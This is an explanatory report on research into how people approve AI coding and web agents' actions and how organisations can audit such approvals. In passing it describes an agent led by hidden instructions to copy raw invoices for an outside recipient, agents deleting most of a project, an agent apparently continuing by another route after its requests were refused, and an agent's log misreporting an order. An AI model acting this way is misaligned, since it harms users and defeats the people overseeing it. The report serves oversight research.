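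A hospital can run a small test itself. Hannou and colleagues based their planted errors on the department's own incident reports and needed about 15 hours to prepare the exercise. They suggest that the second person should enter only after the first has prepared the drug, which would make an independent check possible. The test should include correct doses too, because a checker who objects to every dose will catch every error without telling the correct doses from the wrong ones. Observers should record separately whether the checker noticed the error and whether the patient still got the drug. In Lausanne, some participants knew about the allergy and gave the morphine anyway, because the patient had tolerated it before or because they doubted the record.

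Testing whether a check catches errors takes more pairs than most hospitals would expect. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, 7 of 21 pairs caught the error, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 17% to 55%.

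## Watching people approve the actions of AI agents

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have recorded what people do when an AI agent asks for permission or hands over its work.

Approving a single action is a different check from accepting finished work, which means judging the result, often without having followed how the agent produced it. Doing one check well doesn't make up for skipping the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent may run commands or read secrets, such as passwords, without this appearing in the code that a developer reviews. If an agent repairs a fault correctly but sends a customer list to an outside server along the way, a developer who reads every changed line will find nothing wrong. An agent can also write faulty code using only harmless commands, which give the approver no reason to refuse.

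### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on approving agents' actions. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

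The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Each person contributed one decision, so the margin of error is only about 2 percentage points. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The article includes enough figures to work out how often the testers and the classifier missed the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
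|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%. If people who behaved like the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the number of blocked commands would have risen from 937 to 943. They might have checked a few selected commands more carefully than a long series, but the experiment did not test that.

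Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers may have stopped reading after approving many harmless commands, but Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to insert the dangerous one. If the vendor inserted it after a fixed time, the fastest clickers would have answered the most prompts by then, and the drop would partly reflect differences between fast and slow testers. If the vendor chose the prompt at random, fatigue is a much better explanation.

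It is hard to tell whether developers would catch more or less than 13.6% in their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. But they did not know which behaviour mattered, so a tester who wanted to impress may have concentrated on finishing the code. The artificial project probably made them less careful, because deleting a folder is less alarming on a disposable machine than on your own, and some testers may have assumed that the vendor had made everything safe. The 13.6% is therefore not an upper bound.

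The article also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands during the experiment. We therefore can't tell how much of the classifier's 89% came from distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones and how much from blocking commands too readily. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones either. If there were only a few, the classifier's score depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

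Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with automated review, so it stood to benefit if people scored low. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, was largely persuaded. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. People's low score is at least consistent with Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use.

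### When harmful requests are common

People refused far more often in two smaller experiments on approving actions. In the first, approvers could not recognise some of the harmful requests from the approval prompt alone. For example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an approver who read the whole prompt would still have no reason to refuse.

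In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different style of prompt. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
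|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging them better may have helped further, but this is uncertain because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. More information also made people slower and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Even the best prompt didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the last two prompts.

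In the second experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved these seven in 96 of 238 cases (40%). They took about eight seconds per decision.

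Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. One of the unrequested actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved and many people would welcome. The approval rate falls to 32% when that call is excluded. Only seven people let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Asking less often did not make people more careful. In a second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People approved 46% of those seven. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. This group saw only the actions they had chosen to be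 asked about, so Yan does not claim that writing rules made people more permissive. The simulated day was also too short to test fatigue. People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, even though the third group let through the most.

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the harmful commands, compared with 55% and 40% for the ordinary prompts in these two experiments. One likely reason is how often harmful requests appeared. They made up half of all requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and seven in 18 in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. People who keep finding harmful requests have a reason to keep reading. Participants in the smaller experiments also only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to complete a coding task. The difference in harmful actions makes the gap more surprising, because Anthropic describes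 its commands as clearly dangerous, while Hossain and colleagues disguised many of theirs. None of the three experiments varied the share of harmful requests, so they cannot show how much of the gap it explains.

Anthropic's design is the most realistic of the three in this respect, because dangerous commands are rare in normal work and approvers encounter them while thinking about something else.

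### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An agent that uses websites can also run into dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors towards choices they would not otherwise make. A common example is a consent box for data sharing that is already ticked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people complete eight tasks on such pages themselves and supervise OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others. The participants did not know the study was about manipulation.

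When supervising, people avoided ten of the 16 kinds of dark pattern more often, four equally often and two less often. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and other bad defaults, but fell from 40% to 25% for forced registration. Each of these percentages is based on only about 11 people.

Despite the improvement, people reported noticing a dark pattern on fewer tasks when supervising (34%) than when working alone (41%). Many avoided the manipulation because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Some of the improvement may also have come from the agent. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested, so even a supervisor who did nothing would have benefited from its choices.

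Supervisors tended to look only where the agent was working. Several ignored the other products on a page, and two inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A person may therefore follow every click and still miss the alternatives that would make a click look wrong.

The study measured approval by showing participants a recording of the agent. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. A tired or distracted person would therefore approve everything by default, whereas a real prompt makes the agent wait. When the agent asked for explicit confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. Anthropic found the opposite. Participants may have paid attention because Operator asked rarely and at moments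 that obviously mattered, or because a researcher was on a video call with them.

People can also miss deception by the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an attacker had turned an agent against them.

### Accepting code that looks finished

The most detailed recordings so far concern finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the test. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

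The researchers recorded each participant's screen, typing and cursor. Smart glasses recorded gaze and filmed what the wearer saw, and a watch measured heart activity and breathing.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). Among the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 cases. They had rarely just accepted the code, though. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

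| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways, one through a general check and one by reading the code. An auditor who counted any additional check as a performed check would have found 92% compliance, yet participants fixed fewer than half of the defects.

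In one task, the agent had to write code that adds up a customer's charges and subtracts refunds, but its version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a sensible test of a cancelled charge. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. Five participants in the study produced evidence of a defect but did not realise what it meant.

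After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first. The share who made an additional check hardly changed (92% before and 91% after), so the improvement came from better checking. An audit that recorded only whether people checked would have missed this. Because everyone received the results, there was no comparison group, and practice may have helped as much as the feedback.

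Participants also seemed to become more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a failed test, they resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9%). This fits the idea that one success is enough to restore trust, but the 9% figure comes from only six people. It is also suspiciously low, because participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session. If their alertness had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about that level. Chance and differences between the tasks probably explain part of the drop. Detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, although the gap between 50% and 9% remained significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

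### Looking for signs of scrutiny

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, gaze recordings were not a reliable way for an auditor to tell whether someone was really checking. Participants' eyes came to rest 147 times a minute on tasks where they resolved the defect and 167 times on tasks where they missed it, but this gap mostly reflected differences between people. Among the 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed the other, eyes came to rest about seven more times per minute on the task they got right. The watch data did not distinguish good checking from bad at all.

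Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, which only those who found the defect needed to do. Long pauses in typing were also more common when participants succeeded. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, which an observer could mistake for inattention.

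Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat useful, unlike their confidence. When someone rated their checking on a task as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on it and run the code more often. The ratings did not show which participants were the most careful, so an auditor could learn more from comparing a person's sessions with each other than from comparing that person with colleagues.

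The best evidence came from classifying what people typed and tested, which takes judgement. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it. The kappa was 0.63, lower than the Sydney hospital study required of its observers. The auditor also needs to know what the defect is to decide whether a test could have exposed it. That is easy when researchers have planted the defect and much harder in a recording of ordinary work.

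The exercises were short, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. People may check more carefully when a fault would cause them trouble later. On the other hand, participants wore recording glasses, which could have made them more careful than usual. Programming skill also mattered, with advanced programmers resolving 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

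### Checking a web agent's answers

Recordings of an agent's work might make checking easier if people could navigate them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent that displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. It also asks for approval before irreversible actions, but the researchers mainly measured whether people could judge its results.

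In the first study, participants ran several live tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket on the screen contained two. The log was the agent's own account, so verifying the order required looking at the basket.

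The second study compared three ways to summarise what an agent had done. Participants found 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested with different questions, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the gaps. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This may help explain the order, because a flowchart shows that the agent visited a sensible page but not that it misread the page.

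The researchers then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and tested it against the original, this time with the tasks balanced between the two. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the original interface and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one. We calculated from the published averages that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface.

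The new interface cut the average time for participants who found an error from 271 seconds to 230. But it also raised average confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. The ticks were based on the agent's own assessment of its work, so participants who relied on them were doing a primed check.

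The third study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The researchers also prepared the summaries by hand, and automatically generated ones might contain more mistakes.

### Observation outside the laboratory

Researchers had observed people checking a machine's proposals in real work before there were AI agents to supervise. Between 2018 and 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray attended six of the London police's trials of live facial recognition. Cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people, and when the software reported a match, officers were supposed to judge whether it was credible before anyone stopped the person. Fussey and Murray's 2019 report covers 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the other 26 people, but four disappeared into the crowd. The software had misidentified 14 of the 22 people they stopped.

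The officers' check therefore filtered out some matches but still let many false ones through. The observers knew this because the police checked the identity of everyone they stopped. They could not tell how many of the 16 rejected matches had been right. An audit of approval prompts has nearly the opposite problem, because the agent carries out what the person approves, but often nobody checks afterwards whether it was a good idea.

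Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI agents, in which observers watch approvals in ordinary work and determine which were mistakes. Researchers have come closer to watching how people supervise agents more generally. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, logged every step as 20 people each completed 20 tasks with a web agent. Participants chose half of the tasks themselves. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they had not mentioned, or to deal with awkward parts of a page. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by when and how often they took over, including a "hands-off" group who rarely did. The logs record interventions but not attention, so a hands-off user may have watched closely and seen nothing to correct, or may not have been watching.

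Observing people directly can help settle that question. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, using their usual agents. The developers shared their screens and explained what they were doing, then drew diagrams of how they supervised an agent.

The developers distinguished between monitoring an agent and waiting for it. While monitoring, they read its reasoning and followed its commands and file changes. While waiting, they planned other work, supervised another agent or did something unrelated. One said, "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube." Another would read for a while, leave, then come back and stop the agent if something looked badly wrong. Most treated reviewing the finished work as a separate stage. A developer who plans to review everything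 at the end may see little reason to watch individual commands, even though some of the commands' effects will not be visible by then.

Park and colleagues did not count approval prompts or record how long developers looked at them, so their study does not give a rate of performed checks. It does show that observers can see some of what they would need to calculate that rate, such as whether the agent's window was open when a command appeared. The developers were probably more attentive than usual, because they had chosen a task that would fit into one session and were explaining their work to a researcher.

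## Session records and approvers' own accounts

No one has published a count of mistaken approvals in everyday work, so the evidence is indirect. Companies keep usage records and sometimes review stored sessions, users report damage in public, and researchers ask developers about their habits.

### Approval rates

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company thinks many people approve commands by reflex.

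That may well be true, but the 97% is weak evidence for it because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are harmful. One approver reads every request and refuses the ten harmful ones and 20 harmless ones they don't want. Another reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the second will probably approve all ten harmful requests. The approval rate alone would prove that people had approved a harmful request only if more than 3% of requests were harmful.

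An automated reviewer can have an even higher approval rate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe Auto-review, in which a second AI agent decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. The reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Codex stops for a person's approval about 200 times less often in this mode than in manual mode, so records from these sessions will contain very few human decisions.

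Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer might like most of a plan and send it back over one step, whereas a request to run tests gives them little to disagree with. So although the gap between 39% and 3% shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes, it doesn't measure their attention.

Independent session logs also show that users often object to an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. A language model did the classifying, and early adopters who publish their sessions may not be typical. Most of these objections came after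 the agent had finished, too late to stop a harmful command.

The approval rate leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. If such rules let through half of the actions that would otherwise need approval, a person sees at most half of those actions.

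Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at 93%. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that people became less careful or that the agent made fewer unwanted requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes, so some of them may have switched from answering prompts to watching the agent.

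### Harm in flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm directly by examining Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. The first measured the severity of any harm. A score of 0 meant something easy to undo, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

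Serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a higher rate in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity it tested.

These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. In this invented example, serious harm is equally common in both modes, and the safety systems flag every harmful session:

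| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and give the safety systems more chances to raise a false alarm. Anthropic does not say what share of sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot rule this out. It also does not give the number of sessions behind the percentages, so they cannot calculate a margin of error.

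Apart from the flagging problem, the users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Some developers may choose manual approval because they are working on a live system, where an error does more damage. The difference could also go in the opposite direction if people use auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks.

The manual sessions may include harmful actions that no person approved. A broad rule lets a command run without a prompt in manual mode, but auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the command to the classifier. The comparison is therefore probably between the two modes as a whole, including their handling of rules, and not between a person and a classifier judging the same requests. It is still useful for choosing a default setting, because people will have their own rules.

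The grading may also favour auto mode. The grader and the classifier are both AI models and may miss the same kinds of harm, in which case the classifier would allow a harmful action and the grader would score the session as safe. Anthropic does not report comparing the grades with human judgements. A fairer test would randomly assign similar users to the two modes, then have people who don't know the mode grade a random sample of sessions from each.

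There is some evidence that approvers do stop harmful actions in real work. To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which the agent had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. It included some because the employee had refused the action, and others because someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. It does not say how many of the 52 actions employees had refused, so we can't compare them with the classifier.

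### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from bug-report pages. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

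They counted user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the approval was automatic, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a sensible choice. At least six reports were in both groups. The 105 reports are therefore not all cases of a user reading a prompt and making the wrong decision.

One prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation. Approving it allowed any code in the script to run, so an observer might record a careful check of the prompt that could not have caught a problem in the script.

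In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear up some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The important decision was to turn off the protection, and an auditor who looked only at approvals would miss it because it did not involve a prompt.

The reports contain little information about inattention. Zhong and colleagues have no category for a user who skimmed a clear prompt and clicked "yes", and people have little reason to describe themselves that way in public. The reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many approvals they were drawn from, and a developer who refuses a command that would have wiped a folder usually has nothing to report.

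Users also can't report damage they haven't noticed. Where the reports showed when the harm was noticed, 83% of users had noticed it immediately, which probably overstates how visible such harm is. Permanent losses may also be overrepresented, because people are more likely to write about a destroyed project than about a file they quickly restored. The collection is most useful as a list of ways approval can fail.

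### What developers say they do

Surveys can reach people whose approvals caused no trouble. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. It asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other sensitive files. Of these developers, 130 (64%) said they often did so for at least one type.

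This figure is high partly because developers could choose from seven types. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review may also be reasonable. The survey did not ask about rules that approve actions in advance, so some developers may have been describing those.

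Developers who were careful with code were not clearly more careful with actions. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. But developers who inspected the exact changes to the code reported reviewing four types of action more closely, including destructive commands.

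Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how carefully they approve actions. Developers who know more about the risks may also be quicker to recognise their own reviews as inadequate. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it gives no reason to think that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But an organisation can't assume that a warning about past incidents will improve its approvals.

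The sample is not representative of developers in general. The researchers received 583 submissions and excluded 380, including 251 completed too quickly. This was probably necessary because bots can easily fill in surveys, but it may also have removed some honest people who answer fast.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a deadline three hours away.

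Some of the survey answers are hard to reconcile. About 70% of the same group said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully. At least 24 people must have made the first claim but not the second. They may have meant that they generally thought hard about which permissions to grant, or they may have given the answer that sounded responsible.

Salerno and colleagues' interviews also reveal a problem with counting refusals. One developer refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. In usage records, each refusal would count as a successful use of the approval prompt, even if the agent then did much the same thing in a way that needed no approval.

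For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found that the developers rarely watched an agent as it worked and did most of their checking afterwards. To save time, the developers often relied on one of four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they reviewed the plan instead of the work.
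- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The first shortcut could also explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few commands. If developers think a good plan guarantees good actions, it makes sense to concentrate on the plan. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I don't care what it does in between." But an agent can depart from its plan, and a permission prompt may be the only warning.

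Later surveys suggest that monitoring is more common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. The interviewees in the earlier research mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company. But someone who checks the agent only once an hour can honestly choose a survey option such as "I intervene when needed".

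### Where self-reports and observation agree

Self-reports and observation agree most closely on the effect of repetition. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. Neither result is conclusive alone, but the survey and the experiment have different weaknesses, so they are less likely to both be wrong. Developers have also told interviewers that they rarely watch an agent work, and researchers observing over a shared screen heard some say they did other things while they waited.

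The agreement is weaker for dangerous requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Both findings could be true, since checking more carefully than usual may still not be enough, or the testers may not have noticed that the request was of a kind they would normally check.

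Someone who approves a harmful command without reading it usually doesn't know they have made a mistake, so they can't report it in a survey. They may not remember how long they looked at a prompt either, and their sign-off isn't reliable evidence, because people also sign off on checks that don't appear in video footage. Honest answers can also be too vague to score. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% said they checked the file named in a request, and 25% said they focused on the command or title. Some of these respondents may call this reading carefully, and for some requests it would be enough. To tell whether it was enough, an auditor needs to see the request and what the approver opened before clicking.

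## Planning an audit of human approvals of agent actions

An organisation can collect this evidence by recording approvers' screens during ordinary work and classifying what each person looked at before answering an approval prompt. Much of the method comes from the audits of cockpits and hospital wards, but approving an agent's commands differs from checking a colleague's work in ways that affect the audit's design.

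### What carries over from cockpits and wards

An agent's own summary can prime an approver, as a colleague's remark can prime a second nurse. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder and describes the command as "remove old build files". An approver who reads this description first will expect a harmless deletion and may not notice that the folder also holds customer records. A participant in research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that an agent's citations "force us to go on the same path". Others accepted a wrong answer because the agent showed evidence for everything they thought to check. As on a ward, the remedy is to check the source, which here is the command itself and the files or systems it would affect.

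There are many more requests to check, though. In Sydney, a double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50 prompts in a session. At the nurses' pace, 50 prompts would take over five hours, so an organisation has to choose which approvals deserve a full check.

Approvals are easier to record than bedside checks but harder to interpret. A screen recording captures every window the approver opened, and two coders can replay it repeatedly. A nurse has to pick up a vial to check it, but an approver who reads a command carefully may not move at all. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent a smaller share of their time typing when they fixed a silent defect than when they missed one.

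Approvers also often have nothing like a prescription to compare the action with. An engineer who asks an agent to repair failing tests doesn't list the commands it may use, so the engineer has to judge whether a command is sensible. Nurses in the simulations were worst at this kind of judgement.

People who approve agent actions may not catch errors at the same rate as nurses or pilots. A second nurse checks a trained colleague who is following a written procedure, while an agent makes mistakes that few people would make, and an attacker can manipulate it with hidden instructions. But the audit doesn't depend on those rates. It requires only that people sometimes approve without checking and that a recording can reveal some of these cases. The first is well supported, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. For the second, Dissanayake and colleagues could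 usually tell from recordings and logs whether a participant had tested the relevant risk, although they had planted the defects and knew what to look for.

The evidence on priming is weaker. People clearly rely on agents' accounts of their own work, but none of the experiments described so far randomly varied whether approvers saw the summary before the command. A person's check of an agent could even be more useful than a second nurse's check of the first, because a person and an agent may be less likely than two nurses to make the same mistake, but that advantage disappears if the approver reads only what the agent wrote.

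### Which approvals matter

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that people should concentrate on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, involve a lot of uncertainty, or affect someone other than the person who assigned the task. An organisation can use these criteria to list such actions for its own systems. The list might include deleting data that has no backup, sending anything to an outsider, changing passwords or access rights, and running commands on a live system.

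The list should describe effects, because similar commands can differ greatly in how easy they are to undo. Shi and DiFranzo point out that restoring an earlier copy of a project brings back its files but doesn't recall a message the agent has sent. Even a test run that looks routine may contact an outside service or expose a secret.

The auditor should write the list before watching any recordings, then classify each prompt by what the command would do, not by the agent's description of it. A misleading description could keep a dangerous command out of the sample.

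The auditor also needs the agent's full log, because saved rules and automated reviewers allow some consequential actions without showing a person an approval prompt. The report should count these actions separately, because otherwise a team could raise its score by switching off the prompts that people answer badly.

### What a proper check consists of

For each kind of action on the list, the organisation should specify what the approver has to look at before answering. For example:

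| Action | What the approver should look at | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite files | The full command and the files it would affect | The agent's description of the files |
| Run a script | The contents of the script | The name of the script |
| Send a file | The recipient and the file itself | The recipient and the file's name |
| Change a live database | The full command and the number of records it would change | A successful test on a copy |
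| Book a flight | The itinerary, final price, travellers and restrictions | A question such as "Shall I proceed?" |

The flight example comes from Shi and DiFranzo, who also recommend documenting who does a check, what evidence they receive, how it differs from the evidence the agent used, and what happens if the check fails. Published descriptions of agents rarely include this. Of the 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources they examined, only six clearly showed a pause or review before a consequential action, and only four clearly described an independent checker. The sample was not representative, one person did most of the coding, and the systems may have unpublished controls. Still, an organisation should expect to write its own definition of a check rather than rely on the supplier's documentation for one.

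Asking the agent whether its command is safe should not count as an independent check. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the unusual cases. On a recording, this looks diligent, but the agent is still assessing its own work. A second AI model may be more useful, but it can miss the same problems as the first, so the auditor should record its use separately.

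The organisation should also try each check itself. If the approval prompt cuts off long commands, or the approver has no access to the affected database, a proper check is impossible. The auditor should record it as impossible, because blaming the approver would hide a fault in the design.

### Recording sessions with consent

Approvers should know what the organisation will record, why, who will watch the recordings and when they will be deleted. They may find it hard to refuse their own manager, so someone outside their chain of command should ask for their consent. They should be able to decline without giving a reason and to pause the recording when something private appears. The auditor should count the refusals, as in an airline audit.

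Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private records to people who don't need to see them. They recommend limiting what the records are used for, who can open them and how long the organisation keeps them. Customers whose data appear on the screen haven't agreed to the recording, so the auditor should mask their details or leave out those sessions.

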